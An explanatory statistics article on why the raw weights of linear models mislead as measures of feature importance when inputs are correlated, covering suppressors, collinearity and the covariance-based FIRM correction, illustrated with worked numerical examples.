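# Feature importance in linear scoring functions with correlated inputs: why raw weights mislead and how the covariance matrix corrects them

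## What is a linear score, and what can it mean to call one of its inputs important?

A linear score, or linear scoring function, is a weighted sum of several inputs plus a constant. With inputs x₁ to x_d, the score is

s(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d + b,

or, in shorthand, s(x) = w·x + b. The multipliers form the weight vector w, and b is the constant. Because the formula is so simple, people often take the weights as a measure of feature importance, meaning how much each input matters: a weight far from zero marks an important input, a weight near zero an unimportant one. This works when the inputs share a scale and vary independently of one another. Inputs in real data rarely do, and then a weight can be large for an input that has nothing to do with the outcome. The correction at issue here multiplies the weights by the covariance matrix, a table of how much the inputs vary, singly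 and together.

Many methods produce linear scores. Linear regression picks the weights that minimise the squared gap between the score and a target y, such as a price to be predicted. Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) sorts cases into two classes by whether their score is above or below a threshold. It assumes that each class follows a normal distribution around its own mean, with the same covariance in both. A linear support vector machine also uses a threshold, but it chooses the weights that leave the widest gap between the classes. A probe is a linear score whose inputs are the internal activations of a neural network and whose target is some concept, such as whether a sentence is in the past tense.

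Researchers in all of these fields commonly read importance off the weights. In brain imaging, for example, they train a linear classifier on recordings from many electrodes and use its weights to infer which brain regions are involved in a task. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, call this a widespread misconception. A classifier can have small weights on electrodes that pick up the task-related signal and large weights on electrodes that don't.

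### Variance, covariance, correlation and conditional expectation

We can introduce the statistics with an invented harbour of eight boats. Each price is the average for that type of boat, in thousands of euros.

| Length (m) | Berths | Number of boats | Average sale price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3 | 3 | 22 |
| 6 | 5 | 1 | 30 |
| 10 | 3 | 1 | 42 |
| 10 | 5 | 3 | 50 |

The mean length is 8 metres and the mean number of berths is 4. The variance of an input is its average squared distance from the mean. Every boat is 2 metres from the mean length, so the variance of length is 4, and its square root, the standard deviation, is 2 metres. Every boat is one berth from the mean number of berths, so both the variance and the standard deviation of berths are 1.

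Covariance is the average product of two inputs' distances from their means. Six of the eight boats are either long with many berths or short with few, and each contributes +2. The two mixed boats contribute −2 each, so the covariance is (12 − 4)/8 = 1. Covariance depends on the inputs' units, so statisticians divide it by both standard deviations to get the correlation, which always lies between −1 and 1. Here it is 1/(2 × 1) = 0.5. Independent inputs have a correlation of zero, though the reverse need not hold, because correlation only measures straight-line relations. The covariance matrix Σ has the variances 4 and 1 on its diagonal and the covariance 1 in the other two places.

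A conditional expectation is an average over only those cases in which some input has a given value. The 10-metre boats in this harbour have 4.5 berths on average, and the 6-metre boats have 3.5. Knowing a boat's length therefore helps predict its number of berths, and this correlation causes most of the trouble with using weights to measure importance.

### Units and standardised weights

Suppose that a dealer predicts prices with the score

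s = 5 × length + 4 × berths − 20.

A 10-metre boat with five berths gets 50 + 20 − 20 = 50, and the score matches the average price of all four types. Now the dealer records length in centimetres. The same boat is 1,000 centimetres long, so the weight of length must drop from 5 to 0.05 to keep every prediction the same. Length had a larger weight than berths in metres, but in centimetres the weight of berths is 80 times that of length.

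So raw weights can't be a measure of importance on their own, even before correlation enters. Zien, Krämer and colleagues (2009), in *The Feature Importance Ranking Measure*, make the point in general form: multiply an input by any positive number, divide its weight by the same number, and its apparent importance changes at will while the trained model stays exactly as it was. (Retraining in the new units is a separate matter. Ordinary least squares gives the same predictions again, whereas methods that penalise large weights may not.)

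*A hybrid econometric-machine learning approach for relative importance analysis* (2018) describes standardising as the most common remedy, which means multiplying each weight by the standard deviation of its input. In matrix form, β = D w, where D is the diagonal matrix of standard deviations. For length this gives 2 × 5 = 10 in metres and 0.02 × 500 = 10 in centimetres, and for berths it gives 1 × 4 = 4. The entry βⱼ is the change in the score when input j rises by one standard deviation and the other inputs stay fixed. Statistics textbooks often also divide by the standard deviation of the target, which rescales every entry by the same factor and so doesn't change the ranking.

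*Common pitfalls in the interpretation of coefficients of linear models*, from scikit-learn's documentation, fits a nearly unpenalised linear regression to 534 people from the 1985 Current Population Survey, with the base-10 logarithm of hourly wage as the target. Union membership looks like the most important input by raw weight. Not being a member has a weight of −0.117, compared with −0.031 for each year of age. But union membership is either 0 or 1, while ages in the survey have a standard deviation of nearly 12 years. When each weight is standardised by multiplying it by its input's standard deviation, age has a weight of about 0.36 in size and union membership about 0.045, and the three largest weights are those of age, experience and education.

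Standardising does not account for correlation between inputs. The matrix D contains only their standard deviations, so βⱼ would be the same whether the inputs were perfectly correlated or uncorrelated. Zien and colleagues raise the same objection to a sensitivity measure by the statistician Jerome Friedman, which for a linear score equals the absolute value of βⱼ. They note that a change in one input may accompany a change in another, which also affects the score.

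### Three questions behind one word

In the wage example, the weight of age is negative before and after standardising, even though wages rise with age in the raw data. The weight and the trend are both correct. If education and experience stay fixed, another year of age lowers the predicted wage by about 7%. If experience also rises by a year, its weight of +0.035 slightly more than cancels age's weight of −0.031, and the predicted wage rises by about 1%.

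The first of these calculations describes a person who gets older while education and experience stay the same, and such a person hardly exists in these data. In the five records that scikit-learn prints, age always equals years of education plus years of experience plus six, and the averages for the whole survey fit the same rule to within a hundredth of a year. The score still gives a definite prediction for such a person, but whether that prediction is of interest depends on which of at least three questions one wants to answer.

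One way to measure an input's importance is by how much the score changes when that input changes and the others keep their values. For a linear score, this is the weight wⱼ per unit of the input, or βⱼ per standard deviation, and it is the same for every case. The data matter only for the standard deviation used in βⱼ. *Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) calls this functional relevance. An input is functionally irrelevant if the prediction function doesn't depend on it, which for a linear score means its weight is exactly zero. A refused loan applicant is asking about this kind of importance. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) says the explanation in that case should be of the particular model the bank uses, because the applicant wants to know what to change.

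**Letting the other inputs follow.** How does the score vary with an input when the others vary along with it, as they do in the data? Zien and colleagues answer with the conditional expected score,

qⱼ(t) = E[s(X) | Xⱼ = t],

the average score over all cases in which input j has the value t. If qⱼ is flat, knowing the input does nothing to change the score one should expect. In the harbour the average score is 48 for 10-metre boats and 24 for 6-metre boats, a difference of 6 per metre. Of this, 5 comes from the length itself. The other 1 comes from berths, because each extra metre brings a quarter of a berth with it on average, at 4 per berth.

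**Relation to the target.** Importance can mean that an input is related to the target, which is what the score was meant to predict. This sense depends only on the input and the target, not on the score. In *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2021) argue that an input should be called important only if it has some statistical dependence on the target. They contrast this with importance as influence on the model's decision, which for linear models means having a non-zero weight. The brain-imaging case shows why one might require dependence on the target. In the example of Haufe and colleagues, a surgeon deciding where to cut needs to know where a brain function is located. An engineer building a brain-computer interface mainly needs accurate predictions, and can accept weights that don't show location.

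### The same score in two harbours

A second harbour has the same four types of boat at the same average prices, but two boats of each type, so length and berths are independent. The dealer's score and the standard deviations are unchanged. The table gives each answer per extra metre and per extra berth, in thousands of euros.

| | Correlated: metre | Correlated: berth | Independent: metre | Independent: berth |
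|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in score, other input fixed | 5 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Change in average score, other input free to vary | 6 | 9 | 5 | 4 |
| Change in average sale price | 6 | 9 | 5 | 4 |

In the independent harbour all three rows agree, so it doesn't matter which question one asks. In the correlated harbour the figure for a berth rises from 4 to 9, because a boat with one more berth is on average also a metre longer. In standardised terms, the weights are 10 for length and 4 for berths. When the other input is free to vary, the figures are 12 and 9, so length leads by less.

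The weight vector is the same in both harbours, so the weights alone can't tell us which column applies. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) make the same point about models in general in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, arguing that weights that cancel noise when inputs are correlated would have a completely different interpretation if the inputs were independent. Answering any question beyond the effect of changing one input alone requires the data, or at least their covariances.

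Correlation between inputs also makes it harder to assign each one a share of the result. The squared correlation between an input and the score is the fraction of the score's variance that a straight line in that input accounts for. In the independent harbour, the fractions are 86% for length and 14% for berths, which add up to 100%. In the correlated one, they are 92% and 52%, which add up to 144% because some of the variance is counted for both inputs. *High-dimensional regression and variable selection using CAR scores* (2010) notes that there is general agreement on ranking uncorrelated inputs by their individual correlations with the target, but that when inputs are correlated, the squares of these correlations no longer add up to the fraction of variance that the inputs jointly explain.

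In the correlated harbour, the 5 for length is still the exact effect on the dealer's score of an extra metre with no extra berth, and two of the eight boats show that length and berths don't always go together. *On relationship between regression models and interpretation of multiple regression coefficients* (Varaksin, 2012) describes pairwise independence of the inputs as the only case in which interpreting the weights of a multiple regression is meaningful, which seems too strong. However, we can't infer from the weight alone how scores or prices vary with length across the harbour.

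*How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) offers some evidence of how much the choice of question matters outside toy examples, though it used random forests, which are not linear. It ranked the inputs of several datasets twice, once with background values drawn without regard to correlation and once with values drawn only from similar cases. On a scale where 1 means identical order, agreement between the two rankings was 0.80 to 0.82 for insurance data but only 0.47 to 0.58 for Californian house prices. The largest shifts came with strongly correlated inputs such as latitude and longitude.

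### When the score and the target part ways

The last two rows of the harbour table measure different things, although they agree in both harbours. They agree because the dealer's score for each type of boat equals that type's average price. Suppose that in a third harbour, with the same boats as the first, prices depend only on the age of the engine, which is unrelated to length or berths. If the dealer keeps using the old score, the average score still rises by 6 per metre and 9 per berth, but the average price doesn't rise with either.

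Zien and colleagues saw a milder version of this in a simulation. They trained a support vector machine on a small logical formula that it could not learn perfectly, then computed their importance measure twice, once from the machine's scores and once from the true labels. The results differed, which they took as a sign that the measure helps us understand the learner rather than the problem. That seems right, because an analysis of a score is evidence about the target only to the extent that the score predicts the target well.

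The three questions don't cover everything people mean by importance. Raskutti and colleagues also ask, as separate questions, whether an input adds information once all the others are known and whether intervening on it would change the target. These different senses of importance can disagree. Suppose x₂ is an exact copy of x₁ and the target is 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂. Both inputs have a weight of 0.5 and correlate perfectly with the target, yet neither adds information once the other is known. When the target is not linear, measures of importance can disagree even if the inputs are independent. If the target is 1 when two independent fair coins land differently and 0 otherwise, neither coin alone is related to the target, although the two together determine it.

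For a linear score, the answers to the two questions can differ by any amount. If the dealer's weight for berths changes from 4 to −5 and the correlated harbour stays the same, each extra berth alone lowers the score by 5, but it also comes with an extra metre of length, which raises the score by 5. The average score is then the same for boats with three berths and boats with five, so berths have no visible relation to the score even though their weight is the same size as the weight for length.

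## Why can an irrelevant input get a large weight and a relevant one a small weight?

The dealer's weight of −5 for berths was only hypothetical, but fitting a score to data can produce weights that mislead just as badly. Least squares, the usual method of linear regression, gives

w = Σ⁻¹ Cov(x, y),

where Cov(x, y) lists each input's covariance with the target and Σ⁻¹ is the inverse of the covariance matrix. The equation is easier to read as Σw = Cov(x, y). Its left side lists each input's covariance with the score, so under the best weights every input covaries with the score exactly as much as with the target. If an input failed this condition, the errors would still follow a trend in that input, and adjusting the weights would remove it.

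In the harbour with correlated inputs, length has a covariance of 24 with price, and berths have a covariance of 9. The two conditions are

4w₁ + w₂ = 24
w₁ + w₂ = 9,

and the solution is the dealer's weights, 5 for length and 4 for berths.

We can also calculate the weight of berths in a way that makes the role of the inverse clearer. We first predict each boat's berths from its length. A 10-metre boat has 4.5 berths on average, so one with five has half a berth more than expected. These differences from expectation have a variance of 0.75 and a covariance of 3 with price, so the weight is 3/0.75 = 4. With any number of inputs, a least-squares weight is the slope of the target against the part of the input that a linear prediction from the other inputs misses. It measures what the input adds once the others are known, which can be very different from how closely the input follows the target.

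### Suppressors

Suppose one electrode records a brain signal s plus a heartbeat d, and a second electrode records only the heartbeat, so that x₁ = s + d and x₂ = d. Haufe and colleagues use this as their simplest example. The best weights for recovering s are (1, −1), because x₁ − x₂ = s. Both electrodes get weights of the same size, even though the second records none of the brain signal.

If signal and heartbeat are independent and each has a variance of 1, the conditions for the weights are

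2w₁ + w₂ = 1
w₁ + w₂ = 0.

The second line has a zero because x₂ has no covariance with the signal, and this zero forces x₂ to have a weight. Any weight on x₁ adds heartbeat to the score, and only an opposite weight on x₂ can remove it. x₁ accounts for half the variance of the signal on its own and all of it when combined with x₂. Haufe and colleagues conclude that non-zero weights on both channels show only that the signal is present in at least one of them.

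An input like x₂, unrelated to the target but useful for removing noise from another input, is called a suppressor. It becomes informative once x₁ is known. If x₁ is 3, the signal could have many values, but if x₂ is also 3, the signal must be 0. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, distinguish suppressors from confounders, which influence both the target and another input. A watermark that appears mostly on pictures of one class is a confounder. Unlike a suppressor, it is associated with the target in the training data, and a model that relies on it may fail on pictures without watermarks.

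Suppressors are easy to misread. In a medical example from Wilming and colleagues, a blood marker indicates a disease that is equally common in men and women, but the marker's normal level differs between the sexes. A good model subtracts the normal level for each sex, so sex gets a weight, and a clinician who sees that weight may wrongly conclude that sex affects the risk of the disease. Similarly, a model's inputs might be a single electrode's readings before and after a stimulus. The response appears as the change between them, so the earlier reading may get a large weight even though it contains no response.

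Pandey and Elliott (2010), in *Suppressor Variables in Social Work Research*, trace this idea to Mendershausen, who wrote of "clearing variates" in 1939, and to Horst, who introduced the term "suppression" in 1941. Horst separated prediction variables, which correlate appreciably with the outcome, from suppression variables, which barely correlate with the outcome but do correlate with the prediction variables. In his later example, pilots' verbal ability had almost no correlation with their navigation skill, but including it alongside technical ability considerably improved the prediction of that skill.

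In 1974, Conger broadened the definition of a suppressor to any variable that increases the weights of other variables, even if it is itself correlated with the outcome. The narrower sense, in which the suppressor has no relation to the outcome, matters most for interpreting weights because it produces the largest gap between a variable's weight and its relation to the outcome.

Pandey and Elliott also describe a case that comes close to the narrow sense. In Walker's 2003 study of administrators' salaries at educational institutions, level of education had a correlation of only about 0.01 with salary, yet it got a statistically significant negative weight. Adding it raised the share of variance explained from 22% to 36% at private institutions, but only from 26% to 28% at public ones. Pandey and Elliott advise against discarding inputs merely because they are uncorrelated with the outcome.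 This is good advice for prediction, so a well-built score may well contain suppressors.

### A suppressor with twice the weight

Haufe and colleagues constructed a second example in which the irrelevant input has the larger weight. Two classes, coded +1 and −1, have means of (1.5, 0) and (−1.5, 0). Within each class the inputs follow a normal distribution with the covariance matrix

[ 1.02  −0.30 ]
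[ −0.30  0.15 ].

The second input has the same distribution in both classes, so it can't distinguish them. For such data, the best linear score is that of LDA, whose weights are the inverse of the within-class covariance matrix times the difference between the class means, here (3, 0). The determinant of the matrix is 1.02 × 0.15 − 0.30² = 0.063, which gives

w = (1/0.063) × (0.15 × 3, 0.30 × 3) ≈ (7.1, 14.3).

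Only the ratio matters for separating the classes, so we can write the weights as (1, 2). (Least squares with the class codes as the target gives the same ratio.)

The factor of 2 comes entirely from the noise. Within a class, x₁ falls by 0.30/0.15 = 2 on average for each unit that x₂ rises, so adding 2x₂ to x₁ cancels the part of the noise that x₂ can predict. The variance within each class drops from 1.02 for x₁ alone to

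1.02 + 4 × 0.15 − 4 × 0.30 = 0.42

for the score, while the class means stay 3 apart. The correlation with the class is 0.83 for x₁, zero for x₂ and 0.92 for the score. (Haufe and colleagues report 0.04 for x₂, which reflects the particular sample they drew.) If the classes are equally common, x₁ alone misclassifies about 7% of cases, and the score about 1%. The second input is therefore very useful and has no relation to the class. The covariance correction gives x₂ an importance of zero.

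Part of x₂'s large weight comes from its units, since x₂ varies much less than x₁. Over all the data, the standard deviations of x₁ and x₂ are 1.81 and 0.39, so their standardised weights are 1.81 and 0.77. Standardising puts x₁ first, but x₂'s weight is still 43% of x₁'s. With just one relevant input and one suppressor, this ratio always equals the size of the correlation between them, so the suppressor's standardised weight can't exceed the relevant input's.

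With three inputs, one that contains no signal can have the largest standardised weight in absolute value. For example, two electrodes might each record the signal plus the heartbeat, with independent noise of variance 0.1, while a third records only the heartbeat. The weight for the signal is split between the first two, but the third has to cancel the heartbeat in both. The standardised weights are then 0.69, 0.69 and −0.95.

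### Zero weights and reversed signs

The opposite error is to dismiss a relevant input because of its small weight. For two inputs, the standardised weights depend on just three correlations. If r₁ and r₂ are the correlations of the inputs with a standardised target and r₁₂ is the correlation between the inputs, then

β₁ = (r₁ − r₂r₁₂)/(1 − r₁₂²) and β₂ = (r₂ − r₁r₁₂)/(1 − r₁₂²).

In *Simpson's Paradox is suppression, but Lord's Paradox is neither*, Nickerson and Brown (2019) work through several cases with r₁ = 0.44 and r₁₂ = 0.60. The table gives their results, plus an added row for r₂ = 0.264 calculated with the same formulas.

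| Correlation of x₂ with target | Weight of x₁ | Weight of x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.10 |
| 0.264 | 0.44 | 0 |
| 0.10 | 0.59 | −0.26 |
| 0 | 0.69 | −0.41 |
| −0.20 | 0.88 | −0.73 |

When the second input's correlation with the target is 0.264, the two are clearly related, but the input's weight is zero. This is because 0.264 is exactly the correlation it would have if it were related to the target only through x₁ (0.44 × 0.60). At lower positive correlations, its weight is negative. A negative weight occurs whenever the correlation between the inputs is greater than the ratio of the smaller to the larger correlation with the target. The weight of x₁ more than doubles from the top of the table to the bottom, although its correlation with the target never changes.

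A weight can be useful even when its sign is the opposite of the input's correlation with the outcome. Nickerson and Brown show that this reversal is the same phenomenon as the strong form of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend reverses once the data are split into groups. In a comparison of treatments for kidney stones, open surgery succeeded in 78% of cases and a less invasive procedure in 83%. Yet open surgery did better for both large stones (73% against 69%) and small ones (93% against 87%). Its overall success rate was lower because far more of its patients had large stones, which are harder to treat. In a linear score with type of treatment and stone size as inputs, open surgery would get a positive weight despite its negative correlation with success. A patient choosing a treatment should go by the weight, but the correlation is the better guide for guessing a patient's outcome from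 the treatment alone.

### Near-duplicates and unstable weights

Two adjacent electrodes may record almost the same thing. Suppose two standardised inputs have a correlation of 0.95 with each other, and correlations of 0.80 and 0.75 with the target. The fitting method strongly affects how the weight is divided between them. Many methods add a penalty for large weights to the squared error. The lasso penalises the sum of their absolute values, and ridge regression penalises the sum of their squares.

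| Method | Weight of x₁ | Weight of x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 0.90 | −0.10 |
| Lasso, penalty 0.1 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Ridge, penalty 0.1 | 0.54 | 0.21 |
| Ridge, penalty 0.5 | 0.36 | 0.27 |

Suppose two identical inputs need a total weight of 1 between them. The lasso's penalty is the same for (1, 0) as for (0.5, 0.5), so if the inputs differ slightly, the lasso may give all the weight to the one that predicts a little better. Ridge's penalty is 1 for (1, 0) but only 0.5 for (0.5, 0.5), so ridge tends to spread the weight. With ten near-duplicates, ridge would give each about a tenth of the total, and a strongly relevant group could look like ten minor inputs. The lasso's choice can also be arbitrary. If a new sample swapped the correlations of 0.80 and 0.75, the lasso would keep x₂ and drop x₁.

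Least squares has a different problem. If the correlation of x₂ with the target were 0.77 instead of 0.75, the weights would be 0.70 and 0.10 instead of 0.90 and −0.10. A change of 0.02 in one correlation flips a sign. Statisticians measure this sensitivity by the variance inflation factor,

VIFⱼ = 1/(1 − Rⱼ²),

where Rⱼ² is the fraction of the variance of input j that the other inputs explain. The sampling variance of a least-squares weight is VIFⱼ times what it would be if the inputs were uncorrelated. With two inputs, a correlation of 0.5 gives a factor of 1.3, a correlation of 0.9 gives 5.3, and a correlation of 0.99 gives 50.

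With 100 cases, two standardised inputs and errors with a standard deviation of 1, each weight has a standard error of 0.1 if the inputs are uncorrelated, but about 0.7 if their correlation is 0.99. At that correlation, the sum of the two weights has a standard error of only 0.1, while the standard error of their difference is 1.4. So the data determine the pair's total weight but hardly constrain how it is divided. Predictions stay accurate as long as new cases have the same correlation, because the two inputs then rise and fall together and the predictions depend mainly on the sum of the weights.

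Friedman and Wall (2005), in *Graphical Views of Suppression and Multicollinearity in Multiple Linear Regression*, connected this problem to suppression. They held the correlations of two inputs with the target fixed and varied the correlation between the inputs. Nazifi and Fadishei (2022), in *Supsim*, explain that each region of the resulting graphs corresponds to a case, with or without suppression, that earlier writers such as Horst and Conger defined. For example, if two inputs have correlations of 0.44 and 0.10 with the target and 0.6 with each other, their weights are 0.59 and −0.26, and together they explain 24% of the variance. If the correlation between them is 0.9 instead, the weights are 1.84 and −1.56, and the inputs together explain 65% of the variance, though neither explains more than 19% alone.

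The statistician Ronald Christensen, in *Comment by Christensen and Reply*, is wary of such a fit. When two inputs are almost identical, the score depends on the tiny difference between them, and small measurement errors can produce a difference that happens to match the target. He sees no way to tell luck from a real effect except by collecting more data. His doubt applies to extreme cases like this one, but it doesn't show that all suppressors are due to chance. In Haufe and colleagues' two-class example, the variance inflation factor is only 1.2, so a check for collinearity would find nothing wrong, and more data wouldn't move the weights from (1, 2).

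### Why sparse weights don't solve the problem

The lasso, which sets most weights to zero, can keep an irrelevant input and drop a relevant one. It keeps inputs that reduce the error, and suppressors do. In the heartbeat example, the standardised weights under least squares are 1.41 for the first electrode and −1 for the second, which is unrelated to the target. A lasso penalty of 0.1 shrinks these weights to 1.07 and −0.66, and removing the second electrode takes a penalty of about 0.29. In the near-duplicates example, a penalty of 0.1 was enough to remove an input with a correlation of 0.75 with the target.

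Haufe and colleagues point out more generally that a score with few non-zero weights may extract a signal present in many channels, and a score with many may extract a signal present in only one. They accept the use of penalties, which are often necessary when data are scarce, but reject the belief that a simple weight vector implies a simple pattern in the data.

A strong enough ridge penalty pushes the weights towards the relevant input. In the two-class example, adding 2.85 to both diagonal entries of the within-class covariance matrix before inverting it changes the weights from (1, 2) to (1, 0.1), which seem to reflect the irrelevance of x₂ much better. But the score's variance within each class is then 0.96, compared with 0.42 for the best score and 1.02 for x₁ alone. The weight of x₂ is small only because the score now barely uses x₂ to remove noise.

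## How does the covariance matrix turn weights into a corrected importance vector?

The heavy ridge penalty made the weights look right only by making the score worse. Zien and colleagues leave the trained score unchanged and measure how much its average varies with each input. They call this the Feature Importance Ranking Measure, or FIRM. For a linear score with normally distributed inputs, FIRM multiplies the weights by the covariance matrix, then divides each entry of the result by the standard deviation of its input.

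### From average scores to a formula

FIRM is the standard deviation of the conditional expected score qⱼ(t), the average score when input j equals t, over the values that the input takes in the data:

Qⱼ = sd(qⱼ(Xⱼ)).

In the harbour with correlated inputs, long boats score 48 on average and short boats score 24. These averages are 12 above and 12 below their mean of 36, so the FIRM of length is 12. Boats with five berths average 45 and boats with three average 27, so the FIRM of berths is 9.

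The standard deviation counts each value of the input according to how often it occurs, so a value that raises the score a lot but rarely occurs adds little. Its square is also one part of the score's variance, which always equals the variance of the conditional averages plus the average variance around them. The dealer's score has a variance of 156. Of this, 144 comes from the difference between long and short boats, and the remaining 12 from differences among boats of the same length. Knowing input j therefore reduces the variance of the score by Qⱼ² on average, and Qⱼ can never exceed the standard deviation of the score.

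The definition also applies to nonlinear scores, and the feature can be a function of the inputs, such as the product of two inputs or a yes-or-no condition on one of them. Zien and colleagues describe finding the average score for every value of t as infeasible in general, but it becomes easy if the score is linear and the inputs are jointly normal.

The average of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the averages, so for a linear score

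qⱼ(t) = w₁E[X₁ | Xⱼ = t] + … + w_d E[X_d | Xⱼ = t] + b.

All we need, then, is how each of the other inputs behaves on average when input j equals t. For jointly normal inputs with means μ₁ to μ_d, this average follows a straight line:

E[Xₖ | Xⱼ = t] = μₖ + (Σₖⱼ/Σⱼⱼ)(t − μⱼ).

Here Σₖⱼ is the covariance of the two inputs and Σⱼⱼ is the variance of input j, so their ratio is the least-squares slope of input k against input j. The remainder from this fit is always uncorrelated with input j. When the inputs are jointly normal, the remainder is also independent of input j, so it averages zero at every t and the line gives the exact average of input k there.

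Substituting these lines into the score gives

qⱼ(t) = s(μ) + (t − μⱼ)(Σⱼ₁w₁ + … + Σⱼ_d w_d)/Σⱼⱼ.

The sum in the second bracket is entry j of the vector Σw. The conditional expected score is therefore a straight line with slope (Σw)ⱼ/Σⱼⱼ. Its standard deviation is the size of this slope times the standard deviation of the input, √Σⱼⱼ, which comes to |(Σw)ⱼ|/√Σⱼⱼ. If we drop the absolute value and collect the entries for all inputs, we get the corrected importance vector

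Q = D⁻¹ Σ w.

The formula also holds when the inputs aren't normally distributed, as long as the average of each other input, given input j, is a straight-line function of input j.

### Reading the formula

Since Σ = D R D and β = D w, the same vector can be written as

Q = D⁻¹ D R D w = R β.

For a single input, with rⱼₖ as the correlation between inputs j and k, this means

Qⱼ = βⱼ + the sum of rⱼₖβₖ over all other inputs k.

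An input's importance is its own standardised weight plus the standardised weight of every other input, each multiplied by the correlation between the two inputs. The dealer's standardised weights are 10 for length and 4 for berths, and the correlation is 0.5. Length gets 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 12 and berths get 4 + 0.5 × 10 = 9. More than half of the importance of berths comes from length's weight.

There is also a form without any matrix. An input's covariance with a weighted sum is the weighted sum of its covariances, so entry j of Σw is simply Cov(xⱼ, s), and

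Qⱼ = Cov(xⱼ, s)/sd(xⱼ) = Corr(xⱼ, s) × sd(s).

In practice, one can compute the score for each data point, then compute each input's covariance with the score. With 10,000 inputs, this takes 10,000 covariances, whereas the full covariance matrix has about 50 million distinct entries.

The last form also shows that ranking inputs by the size of Q gives the same order as ranking them by the size of their correlation with the score. Doubling every weight doubles Q but does not change the ranking. To compare different scores, Zien and colleagues recommend rescaling each to a variance of 1, which makes Q equal to the correlations. For the dealer's score, the correlations are 0.96 for length and 0.72 for berths.

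FIRM is a standard deviation, so it can't be negative. The sign of (Σw)ⱼ is still useful because it shows whether the average score rises or falls as the input rises, which the sign of the weight does not. If the dealer's weight for berths were −3, the average score would still rise by 2 per berth, because each extra berth comes with an extra metre on average, and Q for berths would be +2.

Changing an input's units has no effect on Q. If the dealer switches from metres to centimetres, the covariance of length with the score rises from 24 to 2,400 and the standard deviation from 2 to 200, so their ratio is 12 in both cases. (Reversing the direction of a scale, such as recording depth as negative height, changes only the sign.)

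This requires dividing by the standard deviation. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) uses Σw, without the division, as an importance map for linear models. In the harbour example, Σw is (24, 9) with the first input in metres and (2,400, 9) with it in centimetres. Omitting the division does no harm when all inputs share a unit, as with voltages at several electrodes. It may even be preferable there, because Σw shows in volts where the score is most strongly reflected. With mixed units such as metres and berths, Σw depends on the choice of units, just as the raw weights do.

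### Inputs with only two values

Many inputs, such as union membership in the wage survey, take only two values. Their distributions are far from normal, but the formula is exact for them because a straight line can always pass through two points.

Suppose input j has the value a in a fraction p_a of cases and a smaller value b in the remaining fraction p_b. Let q_a and q_b be the average scores in the two groups. The overall average is p_a q_a + p_b q_b, so the first group lies p_b(q_a − q_b) above it and the second lies p_a(q_a − q_b) below it. The variance of the two averages is

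p_a p_b²(q_a − q_b)² + p_b p_a²(q_a − q_b)² = p_a p_b(q_a − q_b)²,

because p_a + p_b = 1. Taking the square root and keeping the sign gives

Qⱼ = (q_a − q_b)√(p_a p_b).

The formula above can also be derived from the covariance. The input lies p_b(a − b) above its mean in one group and p_a(a − b) below it in the other. Multiplying each group's deviation by the deviation of its average score from the overall mean score, then adding the products weighted by group size, gives a covariance of p_a p_b(a − b)(q_a − q_b). Dividing this by the input's standard deviation, (a − b)√(p_a p_b), gives the formula. Only input j has to be two-valued, and the others can have any distribution. In the harbour example, length again gets (48 − 24) × √(0.5 × 0.5) = 12.

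The factor √(p_a p_b) is 0.5 when both values are equally common and shrinks as one of them becomes rare. Suppose a warning light is on in 1% of cases, and the average score is 10 higher when it is on. Its importance is about 1.0, compared with 5 if it were on half the time with the same difference in scores. Zien and colleagues developed FIRM from a measure for short stretches of DNA, defined as the average score when a stretch is present minus the overall average. The rare light would score 9.9 on that measure. FIRM is better for finding what makes scores differ across a whole dataset, while the older measure is more useful for examining a case in which the light is on.

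The two-valued formula also works for conditions that combine several inputs. Take two independent inputs, each equally likely to be +1 or −1, with weights w₁ and w₂. The condition that both are +1 holds in a quarter of cases. When it holds, the average score is w₁ + w₂ above the constant b. Otherwise it is a third of that amount below b. The importance of the condition is therefore

(4/3)(w₁ + w₂) × √(1/4 × 3/4) = (w₁ + w₂)/√3.

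The condition that the two inputs differ has zero importance, whatever the weights. Each input is +1 half the time whether or not the inputs differ, so the average score is the same in both cases. Zien and colleagues take this zero as a sign that a linear score can't capture that kind of relation.

They also give a matrix formula for datasets in which every input is +1 or −1, and its sign appears to be wrong in one place in the preprint. The formula averages the products of inputs without first subtracting their means, so it needs an offset term, D₀, to make up for this. With n₊ cases of +1 and n₋ cases of −1, out of n in total, the preprint gives the offset as

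(n₊ − n₋)/(2n√(n₊n₋)).

We can test the formula on a single input with the values +1, +1 and −1 and a weight of 1. The score equals the input, so the conditional averages are 1 and −1, and the definition gives 2 × √(2/3 × 1/3) = 0.943. In the matrix formula, the main term is 3/(2√2) = 1.061 and the offset term is 1/(6√2) = 0.118. Adding them, as the printed sign requires, gives 1.179, which can't be right because it exceeds the standard deviation of the score, 0.943. Subtracting the offset gives 0.943, which matches the definition, so the numerator should be n₋ − n₊. The sign error has no effect when the two values are equally common, because the offset is then zero. An ordinary covariance subtracts the means, so it needs no offset.

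### When the averages don't follow a straight line

For other distributions, applying the definition directly to a dataset overstates the importance of continuous inputs. Almost every value of a continuous input occurs only once, so the average score at each value is just the score of that one case. The standard deviation of these averages then equals the standard deviation of the score, and even an irrelevant input would appear to have the greatest possible importance.

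Zien and colleagues suggest instead fitting a straight line to the scores when data are scarce or the dependence is known to be linear. The least-squares slope of the score against input j is Cov(xⱼ, s)/Var(xⱼ). When the input increases by one standard deviation, the line changes by Cov(xⱼ, s)/sd(xⱼ), which is Qⱼ. We can therefore compute D⁻¹Σw for inputs with any distribution, but in general it is a straight-line approximation to FIRM. It never exceeds FIRM in absolute value, because the fitted line can't vary more than the conditional averages do.

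To test this version, they trained a support vector machine on two classes of points in three dimensions. The second dimension carried most of the information about the class and the third was pure noise. The fitted line was steepest for the second dimension and nearly flat for the third, as it should be.

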